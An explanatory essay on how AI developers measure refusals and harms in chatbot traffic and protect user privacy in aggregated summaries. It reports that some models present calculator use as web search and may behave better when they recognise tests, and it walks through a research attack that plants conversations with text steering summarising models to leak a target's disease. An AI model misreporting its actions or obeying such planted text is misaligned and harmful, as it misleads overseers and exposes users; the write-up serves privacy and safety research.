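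Refusals are also hard to count accurately by searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that." In the same study, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two judge models that read the replies agreed that only 20.9% were refusals. The search overcounted because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. It undercounted for Opus 5, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally.

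Published rates from real traffic mostly concern classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that its system for blocking jailbreaks refuses 0.05% of production requests, or one in 2,000. When Anthropic launched its more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and they triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is an upper limit and counts sessions instead of requests. Both also include correct refusals.

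According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many harmless ones would go to a less capable model instead. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. If the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests, roughly 85% of the original diversions were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. The classifiers for the next version, Fable 5.1, also produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though Anthropic says they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

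Refusal rates are worth breaking down by cluster, because an average over all traffic can hide a group of users who are constantly refused. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts written for the benchmark. Together, the models refused 20.0% of 4,226 attempts at clearly harmless requests, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless requests and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so it did not refuse the riskier requests more often. If biologists were refused 20% of the time, the overall rate could still be tiny, because most people ask about code and emails.

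Logs can also help show how refusals affect users. Users who are refused ask for different things from users who get an answer, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) instead compares cases where the same model, given nearly the same prompt, sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Because this variation comes from randomness in how models write, the comparison isolates the effect of the refusal. *RAW* applies this method to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and looks at whether the user sent another message.

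Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest effect for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. Most of the models are older, and Kireyev studied only prompts that a moderation tool had rated at least slightly risky, so some of the refusals were right. Continuing is also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. For GPT-3.5, refusals appeared to make users more likely to continue, though the estimate was very uncertain, and Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who kept retrying the request.

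### Replaying old conversations on new models

Developers can also test a model before release on the hardest conversations from their logs. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built tests from cases that its existing models had handled badly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. Because the company chose these conversations for their difficulty, readers can use the scores to compare models but not to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

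To estimate that, OpenAI replays ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain the method:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and removes identifying details.
2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
3. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
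4. Another model searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counts the familiar ones.
5. After release, the team takes the same measurements on real traffic and compares them with the forecast.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about having used a tool. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts before looking at the real rates.

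The forecasts predicted large changes well. When the rate of a type of banned content changed by at least half between models, replaying predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The team attributes this to many rates staying close to those of the previous model and to a fixed bias in the simulation, which mainly distorted the forecasts for those rates.

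One forecast was far too low. Some OpenAI models use their web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error more to differences between the simulation and the real product than to changes in what people asked. If they are right, better engineering should fix much of the forecasting error.

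Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search found it when the team later simulated that model's release. This is only modest evidence that the method would catch the next new problem, because the team already knew about calculator hacking and it is a single, fairly common behaviour.

Replaying also makes tests harder for models to recognise. Models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better during them. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test, it answered yes for about 99% or more of the conversations in each set of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

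The method is hard to apply to agents, which take actions such as editing files. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, so another model has to simulate the results. The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, its results became realistic enough that a model trying to tell simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance. OpenAI later ran a similar simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

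### Estimating how many users are at risk of suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the number at about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company arrived at such figures. The company wrote a detailed guide to the signs to look for, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used an automated system to detect matching conversations in real traffic. It calls the analysis initial and warns that the results may change materially as the methods improve. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs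 of suicidal thoughts. Unlike the earlier figure, this one counts messages rather than people and includes implicit signs.

OpenAI published no error rates for the detection system, and these rates matter a lot when the system is looking for something this rare. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show signs of suicidal planning. Assume that a classifier detects 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly does not flag 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

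| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Other users | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags are right, or 12.5%. Anyone who treated the flags as a count would conclude that 1.14% of users were at risk, which is almost eight times the true figure. If the error rates are known, there is a standard correction:

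true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here that gives (1.141% − 1%) / (95% − 1%), which is 0.15%. This estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the developer believed that rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.26%, and at 1.1% it would be 0.04%. To estimate the false positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would have to check nearly 40,000 people who showed no signs of suicidal planning.

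Checking a sample of the flags takes much less work. If reviewers read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users and found that 125 were real cases, the developer could multiply 12.5% by the 11,410 flags and divide by the sensitivity of 95%. This again gives 1,500 people, or 0.15%, with a margin of error of about 0.025 percentage points in either direction. But reviewers would have to read the private conversations of 875 people who were not at risk and 125 who were. The developer would also need to know the sensitivity, and measuring it requires finding the people the classifier missed, who in this example are about one in 13,000 of the unflagged users.

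OpenAI may have made corrections like these, but it doesn't say so. If 0.15% were the raw share of users flagged, a false positive rate of 0.15% could produce it even if nobody was suicidal. The real number is surely not zero. Platformer cites a figure of 12.6% for Americans aged 18 to 25 who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so it would be surprising if almost none of ChatGPT's users mentioned such thoughts. The estimate could also be too low, because it doesn't count people who only hint at their plans. We can reasonably conclude that a very large number of people discuss suicide with ChatGPT, but we can't rely on the second digit of 0.15%.

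For the same reason, a later estimate of 0.10% or 0.20% could reflect a change in the classifier rather than in the users. OpenAI says future measurements may not be comparable with these.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated, so what counts as an improvement depends partly on which clinicians rate the replies.

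### Harms too rare to find by sampling

Some of the worst harms are far rarer than suicidal conversations. Suppose that one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. A study on the scale of Anthropic's pilot samples 250,000 conversations. The chance that it includes at least one such attempt is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^250,000 ≈ 22%

So the study would most likely contain no such attempts, and finding none would be very weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. The sample would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of including even one. Yet a provider with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 of them daily.

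Even if the sample includes a case, the developer may not notice it. A cluster needs many similar conversations, and the chance that a sample of 250,000 contains even two such conversations is less than 3%. A single one would end up in a larger cluster, perhaps one about microbiology homework, whose name would give no hint of it. If a cluster needed 100 similar conversations, the developer would have to process about 100 million conversations to expect that many. Removing Clio's privacy thresholds, as Anthropic does for safety investigations, would help reveal small groups but not conversations that were never in the sample.

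Replaying conversations has the same limit. OpenAI says that it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

A developer could instead run a classifier on every conversation. This avoids the sampling problem but makes the false positives much worse. With the 99% specificity from the suicide example, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for every real attempt. Even if the classifier flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000, there would still be about 100 false alarms for every real attempt.

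Williams and colleagues suggest sampling replayed conversations more heavily where trouble is likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. If biology questions made up 1% of traffic and included all of the weapons attempts, a sample of 250,000 biology questions would contain about 25 attempts, compared with an expected 0.25 in a random sample of the same size from all traffic. But this only works when the developer already knows where to look. For harms that are both rare and unexpected, Williams and colleagues recommend other kinds of testing, such as having people deliberately try to make the model fail.

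## Can aggregated summaries still reveal what one person said?

Aggregated summaries can still reveal what one person said, although exposing someone this way takes far more work than reading their conversations. The description of a cluster depends on the conversations in it, so one unusual conversation may affect the wording. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that publishing only aggregate text therefore does not limit how much one person influences it. A private detail may remain after every round of summarising, a group may be so small that people recognise its members, or readers may be able to calculate a number the developer left out.

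### Details that survive

Clio's models are instructed to omit private information, but a summary without names can still reveal a lot about someone. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz ran Clio's summary step on 100 invented medical chats in *CLIOPATRA* (2026). With Claude 3 Haiku, the model Anthropic used in 2024, 53% of the summaries revealed the patient's gender, 49% the disease, 27% a symptom and 22% the age.

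This figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower 1.5% that Tamkin and colleagues measured after the same step. They counted a summary as private only if it pointed to a person, a small group or an organisation, so "A woman with lupus asks about a second drug" would not have counted. They also used ordinary traffic, whereas the invented chats were all about someone's health.

The harm a surviving detail can do depends on what the reader already knows or can find out, and language models have made finding things out much easier. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works using widely available models with web search, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues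 (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, also identified some of the interviewees, and say their software did what would take a human investigator hours. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed its checks. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real names, so some of these matches may be wrong.

These rates don't carry over to Clio, because an interview is a long text about one person, while a cluster description covers hundreds of people in a couple of sentences. But they do mean that a developer can't assume a reader will be too busy to follow up on a clue.

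The simplest kind of leak is a summary that repeats someone's words. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted markers in about 60% of them, such as made-up email addresses, phone numbers and unique phrases. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained markers, and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. The descriptions of 50 of those 52 clusters (96.2%) included at least one marker, but only 51 of the 1,835 markers (2.8%) leaked.

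Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used pattern-matching software to delete email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings. No markers leaked, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, but the deletion probably prevented nearly all the leaks, because all 32 remaining clusters still contained markers. The software also had patterns written to match the markers, which partly guaranteed its success.

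Clio writes new descriptions instead of quoting examples, so *CanaryBench* is a warning about a design that Anthropic avoided. The test also counts only exact copies. If a description mentioned "the only vet on a small island," the software would find nothing to delete and the test would record no leak.

### Small groups and hidden counts

Aggregation thresholds are based on the number of accounts, so a cluster can pass even if the accounts' owners all know each other. Suppose the main employer on the vet's island, a fish-processing plant, closed, and 60 people there then asked a chatbot about bankruptcy. Their cluster might easily pass the threshold. If its description mentioned a small island that had lost its fish-processing plant, anyone who recognised the island would learn that dozens of its few hundred residents were considering bankruptcy, and might start guessing which ones.

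Anthropic calls this small-group disclosure and gives the example of learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable religious congregation. It doesn't set a fixed minimum group size, because the right minimum depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster to 20 real people matters much less if they like swimming than if they want advice on leaving their partners.

Thresholds can also fail when the published numbers have to add up. In Anthropic's example, the developer sorts a cluster of 100 conversations by how frustrated the user was. It reports that 70% were "low" and 29% were "medium," and hides the "high" category because too few people are in it. Every conversation has to be in one of the three categories, so anyone can recover the hidden number:

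100 − 70 − 29 = 1

This works because each percentage point is exactly one conversation. If the cluster had 1,000 conversations and the percentages were the same when rounded to whole numbers, the hidden category could contain anywhere from 2 to 20 conversations.

Anthropic doesn't count a recovered number as a privacy harm unless it leads to one of the disclosures it wants to prevent. That seems right here, since nobody can tell whose conversation the last one was. But a second breakdown of the same cluster could reveal it. Suppose the developer also reported that 99 of the 100 conversations were in English and that all 99 were "low" or "medium." Then the one very frustrated user must have written in another language. If the cluster was about a small island where only one resident writes in Polish, the neighbours would know who it was.

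### Planting conversations to expose someone else's

So far the reader has only looked at what the developer published. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attacker who also influences it. The attacker knows a few facts about a target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. In outline, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker writes conversations that resemble what the target probably asked, and adds text meant to influence the models that will process them.
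2. The attacker submits enough of these to fill a cluster. Clusters in the experiments averaged 50 conversations, so the researchers planted 49 and left room for the target's.
3. If the summary of the target's conversation has kept the known facts, it resembles the planted ones, and the software puts it in the same cluster.
4. The model that describes the cluster reads all the summaries. The planted text leads it to include the disease, which only the target's summary contains.
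5. The attacker finds the description and reads the answer.

The aggregation threshold offers little protection because the attacker supplies the other members of the group. Clio counts accounts as well as conversations, so a real attacker would also have to spread the planted conversations across many accounts.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's own system or any real user. They ran it on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and 100 invented medical chats, which served as the targets and whose diseases came from a list of 47. They tried four families of models. The Claude version used Claude 3 Haiku for the summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the cluster descriptions, because Anthropic had retired the model it originally used for the descriptions.

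As a baseline, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 guess each disease from the three known facts alone, and it was right 22% of the time. They then ran the attack with a cautious attacker, which answers only when the cluster description reveals a disease, and a bolder one, which always answers and guesses when necessary.

| Models running Clio | Targets the cautious attacker answered for | Share of those answers that were right | Targets the bolder attacker got right |
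|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% | 81% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% | 44% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% | 39% |

The paper reports that the attack extracts medical histories in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision, but this headline result comes from the Qwen models. With Claude, the model for which Anthropic designed Clio's prompts, the attack succeeds in 17% of cases. That is still serious, because the attacker knows which 17 of the 100 answers to trust, while someone guessing from the symptoms would not.

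The attack gets much harder as the number of conversations grows, because the target's conversation is less likely to be grouped with the planted ones. In a second set of experiments, the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio ran on Claude models. The cautious attacker extracted the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even in the largest test, every answer this attacker gave was right, while baseline guesses about the same people were right 53.2% of the time.

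Clio's last layer, the model that audits the cluster descriptions, did not help. Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately on 163 descriptions that had revealed a target's disease. The auditor flagged none of them as a privacy violation and gave 57.7% the best possible score. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor made no difference.

The auditor did better in Anthropic's own test, with 98% accuracy, but the private details there were things like names and addresses. In *CLIOPATRA*, the descriptions mentioned a common disease along with an age, a gender and some symptoms, which the auditor treated as too general to identify anyone. That was true for most readers. The attacker could identify the person only because the attacker had chosen those facts to match someone. A more capable auditor might detect that the description was odd, but the description alone wouldn't show that the facts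 had been chosen this way.

The researchers also built a version of the attack that disguises the answer as part of an ordinary-looking description, in case a person checks the clusters before publication. With Claude models, the share of revealing descriptions that mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 26% to 25% of targets.

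Clio's prompts tell the models to remove names, locations and contact details, but not diseases, which could be an objection to the attack. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Clio paper claims to protect private information much more broadly. They also tried the attack on 100 coding conversations that each contained a company's name and a secret access key. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered 56% of the keys. In the other cases, the summary step had not preserved the key. However, the invented users had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably helped keep it in the summaries.

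In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed two remaining privacy risks: harm to whole communities and details that slip through several layers. They didn't mention planted conversations. A privacy consultant who blogs as Ted wrote in *Research highlight* that they should have, since researchers have known for decades that an attacker who can add records can get around a rule based on minimum group size.

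Other companies' systems may have the same weakness, although Annamalai and colleagues only outline how an attack on them might work. OpenAI uses fixed labels, so the model can't repeat a user's disease in free text. But an attacker could still use planted accounts to get around a minimum of 100 users. If the attacker controls 99 of the 100 accounts in a group and knows how the system labelled them, they can subtract those accounts from the totals to find the remaining user's label. The random noise that OpenAI adds to its Signals figures would make this harder.

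### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial College test

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of its pilot with outside researchers and a threat model, a statement of what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. Anthropic aims for the published data to be anonymous. Following draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, it considers whether anyone could single out a person in the data, match the data to information about the same person elsewhere, or draw a specific conclusion about an individual.

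The attacker in this model is what the UK's data protection regulator calls a "motivated intruder," a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. Anthropic assumes that this person also has the most capable AI models, knows how Clio works and has read everything published about the study. The threat model covers four harms:

- **Identity linkage** connects a named person to their use of Claude, for example by showing that they discussed their bankruptcy with it.
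- **Attribute disclosure** reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a medical condition, even if the data never state it.
- **Small-group disclosure** does the same to the members of a small, recognisable group.
- **Organisational disclosure** reveals an organisation's private activity, such as a product it hasn't announced.

The threat model doesn't cover learning that some Claude users are job hunting, since that is true of millions of people. It also leaves out Anthropic's internal use of Clio and the security of Anthropic's servers.

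Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters it planned to publish to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab's researchers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more, to identify users or violate the threat model in some other way. According to Anthropic, they failed to do either. They did link one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project. Many unrelated people were using the software with Claude, and the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from it.

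Anthropic doesn't consider this a violation, because it reveals nothing about an identifiable person or organisation. It also thinks a company's internal tool is very unlikely to show up this way, since many unrelated users would have to be using it and the study excluded business accounts. But a threshold doesn't ensure that users are unrelated, and the staff of a large firm might use an internal tool through their personal accounts.

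In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, change how Clio writes descriptions so that they keep less of the conversations' distinctive phrasing, and run the lab's linking method itself before future releases. Higher minimums should also help protect against small-group disclosure and require anyone planting conversations to control more accounts. However, researchers will see fewer small clusters.

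The test is good evidence that a skilled outsider can't easily identify people from these clusters. The lab couldn't test whether planting works, because it received finished clusters from conversations that Anthropic had sampled in April and May.

Anthropic argues that planting conversations is a possible attack but "far out of proportion to the reward." It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. Enough of the planted conversations would also have to end up in a random sample from a very large amount of traffic, form a cluster above the minimum size, and get past both automated checks and staff who read every description. Anthropic also judged the risk from a dishonest researcher to be low, because researchers don't run the software themselves and Anthropic tries every study on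 WildChat first.

### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is factual: how often would planting succeed against a real study? A rough calculation supports Anthropic. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations from a period with 100 million. The target's conversation has a 0.25% chance of being in the sample. To get 49 planted conversations into it, the attacker would have to submit about 19,600. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did in the largest experiment, the overall chance of success would be

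0.25% × 2% = 0.005%

or one in 20,000. The attacker could submit more conversations, but that wouldn't make the target's any more likely to be sampled. It could even backfire, because the model that describes a cluster reads only 50 summaries from it and might miss the target's.

An attacker's real chance of success could be higher or lower than 2%, because that figure comes from a test with invented targets, a smaller sample than Anthropic's, and an attacker who knew five symptoms and had access to the models Clio was running on. Nobody has published a figure for the live system. Anthropic could produce one by planting invented targets and attack conversations during a real study, without warning the staff who review the clusters.

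The dispute is also about which attacker a developer should plan for, and no experiment can settle that. Annamalai and colleagues respond to the pilot and the audit in the October 2026 version of their paper, arguing that giving outside researchers access and publishing clusters change which attacker to plan for. When only Anthropic's staff could see the output, an attacker would have needed an accomplice inside the company or a way into its systems. In March, Ted, who criticised Clio's design, conceded that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. Since August, Anthropic has published the aggregate data from each project, and it is considering how to expand the program.

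Anthropic accepts much of this in its threat model, which assumes an outsider who has read everything the company publishes. The remaining disagreement is over whether that outsider would bother to plant conversations. Anthropic weighs the effort against the likely reward. This is reasonable for most users, since a jealous ex-husband is unlikely to run hundreds of accounts for months. The reward is much larger if the target is a head of government with a rumoured illness. Annamalai and colleagues apply a stricter standard, by which a system fails if an attacker can learn even a few people's secrets with certainty.

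I think the 2026 pilot posed very little risk to an ordinary Claude user, mostly because of the random sampling, the secret timing and the amount of traffic, and less because of Clio's four layers. Other studies could easily lack those conditions. A study that repeats every month has a predictable sampling period, and a study of one rare illness draws on far fewer conversations. A clinic that ran the same software on all 1,000 of its patients' chats each month and published the clusters would closely match the conditions in which the attack on Claude models worked for 17% of targets.

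## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Planted conversations can expose a user's secrets because Clio does not limit how much one conversation can change the published text. Differential privacy sets such a limit by adding random noise to the results, so that they would probably look much the same with or without any one record. This protection holds no matter what the reader already knows. However, the noise makes the results less accurate, especially for small groups, which safety teams are often looking for.

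### The definition

Let M be the program that turns the data into a published result. M uses randomness, so two runs on the same data can give different results. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any outcome, such as "the count is above 400" or "the description mentions lupus." Suppose D includes the island vet's record and D′ does not. The left side is then the probability of the outcome with her record. It can be at most e^ε times Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the probability without her record, plus δ. The same limit applies with D and D′ swapped.

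Since e is about 2.72, ε = 1 allows a factor of about 2.72, and ε = 10 allows a factor of about 22,000. If ε and δ were both 0, the result would be equally likely with or without any record, so it would not depend on the data and would be useless.

The δ allows for rare failures, and it has to be tiny. A program that picked one conversation at random from a million and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million.

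Now take δ = 0, and suppose a neighbour thinks it equally likely that the vet's record is or isn't in the data. The published result can multiply the neighbour's odds by at most e^ε, so the neighbour's certainty can reach at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For ε = 1, a neighbour who was 50% sure that someone's data was included could become at most 73% sure after seeing the published results. A neighbour who started at 1% could reach at most 2.7%. These are worst-case limits, and most readers would learn much less.

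A "record" can be one conversation or everything one user wrote. If the vet has had 20 chats about lupus, protecting each conversation means the results would look similar if any one of the 20 were missing, but the other 19 could still expose her. Protecting the user means the results would look similar if all 20 were missing.

### A count worked by hand

Suppose each user contributes one conversation, and 400 users are in a cluster about combining medicines. Removing one user changes the count by at most 1. The developer adds noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the largest change one user can cause, divided by ε. With ε = 1, the scale is 1, and the probability density of noise x is ½e^(−|x|).

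Suppose the published number is 401.3. If the true count is 400, the noise was 1.3, and if it is 399, the noise was 2.3. Noise of 1.3 is e times as likely as noise of 2.3, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

The chance that the noise is further than t from zero is e^(−t), which equals 5% when t is about 3. So in 95% of cases, a cluster of 400 would be published as a number between 397 and 403, which hardly matters, but a cluster of four could be published as anything between 1 and 7.

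In practice, the cluster of four would not appear at all. A cluster's name can itself reveal that somebody asked about the subject, so the developer publishes only clusters whose noisy count passes a threshold. If a cluster of one may appear with a probability of at most one in a million, the threshold has to be

1 + ln(1 / (2 × 0.000001)) ≈ 14.1

A cluster of 400 practically always passes. A cluster of four passes about once in 50,000 runs.

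| ε | Highest certainty from even odds (δ = 0) | Range of noise on one count in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% | ±75 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | ±30 |
| 1 | 73% | ±3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | ±0.6 |
| 10 | 99.995% | ±0.3 |

### How repeated releases use up the guarantee

If a developer publishes two results from the same data, each with ε = 1, the guarantee for both together is ε = 2. The guarantee weakens with each result because, if the developer published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the numbers and usually get within 0.3 of the true count.

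Two properties of differential privacy make it practical. Counting every cluster causes no more privacy loss than counting one, because each conversation is in only one cluster. Further computation on the published result adds no privacy loss, because it uses no more private data. A language model can therefore write a description from differentially private counts without weakening the guarantee.

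Users with many conversations are harder to protect. Suppose a developer publishes a monthly report with ε = 1 per conversation, covering only that month's chats. Each conversation appears in one report, so its guarantee remains ε = 1. But a user who had one conversation a month for a year would have a guarantee of only ε = 12, which hardly limits what the reports could reveal about them. Similarly, a user with five conversations in a single report would have a guarantee of ε = 5.

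The usual remedy is to cap each user's influence. Razeghi does this in DP-SPIN, a system that measures how much a collection of texts concerns each subject on a fixed list. DP-SPIN adds up each user's contributions and scales them down if the total exceeds a limit. With a limit of 4, if a user's contributions total 8, each contribution is halved. The noise then has to cover a change of 4 instead of 1, so at ε = 1 its 95% range grows from ±3 to ±12. A lower limit needs less noise but understates what heavy users do, and some of the heaviest users may be the ones a safety team most wants to know about.

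### Urania, Google's private alternative to Clio

Clio's creators thought that free-text descriptions made a formal guarantee difficult. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, get around this by writing the descriptions from keywords alone. Their system works as follows:

1. **Summaries.** A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into an embedding, much as in Clio. Nobody publishes these, so they use up no privacy.
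2. **Private clustering.** A noisy version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The tests used ε from 2 to 10 for this step.
3. **Cluster sizes.** The software adds noise to the size of each cluster, with ε = 1, and skips those below a threshold.
4. **Keyword counts.** For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords each from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts them, adds noise with ε from 1 to 5, and keeps the most common.
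5. **Descriptions.** A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords. It never sees a conversation or a summary.

The keyword list needs protection too, because a word that only one person used could identify them. In the main tests, software proposed three to five keywords per conversation and kept those that many conversations shared, and a model then cut the list to about 200. This used another ε = 1 of the privacy budget. The team also tried a list built from WildChat, which uses none of the budget because WildChat is already public.

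The vet's conversation might add one to the counts for "medication" and "chronic illness." "Lupus" could be on the list if enough other people had discussed it, but "only vet on a small island" could not. This would be true even if the summarising model had failed to follow its instructions and copied out her whole message. Unlike Clio's protections, Urania's guarantee doesn't depend on models following their prompts.

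The guarantee also covers planted conversations, because the definition applies to every possible dataset, including one written almost entirely by an attacker. An attacker who planted 399 of a cluster's 400 conversations still couldn't tell from a noisy count whether the last one was there. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania running on Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% on Clio. Differential privacy guarantees almost nothing at such large values of ε, so the noise gave more protection than the guarantee required. With Qwen models, however, all of the attacker's answers at ε = 50 were correct.

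### How much Urania loses

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For comparison, they built a simplified copy of Clio and measured the share of its topics that Urania also found. The totals below include the ε for cluster sizes and for the keyword list.

| Name of the setting | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
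| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |
| No noise | none | none | no limit | 91% |

The "high privacy" setting lost 92% of the topics, yet its total of ε = 5 could still raise an observer's confidence from 50% to over 99% in the worst case. Liu and colleagues attribute the lost topics mainly to the private clustering. With more noise, it finds fewer usable cluster centres, and some are so far from the data that no conversation is assigned to them. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest.

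The descriptions also became vaguer. For a conversation in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy's title was "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology." A model acting as judge still preferred Urania's summaries in 62–70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored their summaries separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that the judge favored broad descriptions and that people would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

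Some descriptions may match no conversations. If noise pushes an empty cluster past the size threshold, Urania gives it random keywords, and the model writes a description from them. Razeghi points out that a summary can be perfectly private and still be wrong. DP-SPIN therefore checks the model's text against the noisy figures and rejects claims the figures don't support.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an observer could tell that a particular conversation was in the data. They made 100 artificial conversations, one of them a sensitive chat about health, and ran each system 200 times, including the sensitive chat in half of the runs. The observer guessed that the chat was present if any published summary closely resembled it. They measured the observer's success by AUC, the probability that a run with the sensitive chat produces a closer match than a run without it, so 0.5 is equivalent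 to random guessing. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania with ε = 21 and 0.58 for the Clio copy.

With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the test doesn't clearly separate the two systems. It mostly shows that this attack was weak, since a later attack using planted conversations extracted far more from Clio. The proof is a better reason to trust Urania, though it guarantees very little at ε = 21.

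### Newer designs

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) drops the private clustering that caused most of Urania's losses. A model writes a short summary and a few keywords for each text, and software keeps the keywords whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A model then proposes topics based on those keywords and sorts the summaries into them. The system repeats the process within each topic to get subtopics, dividing ε among the levels.

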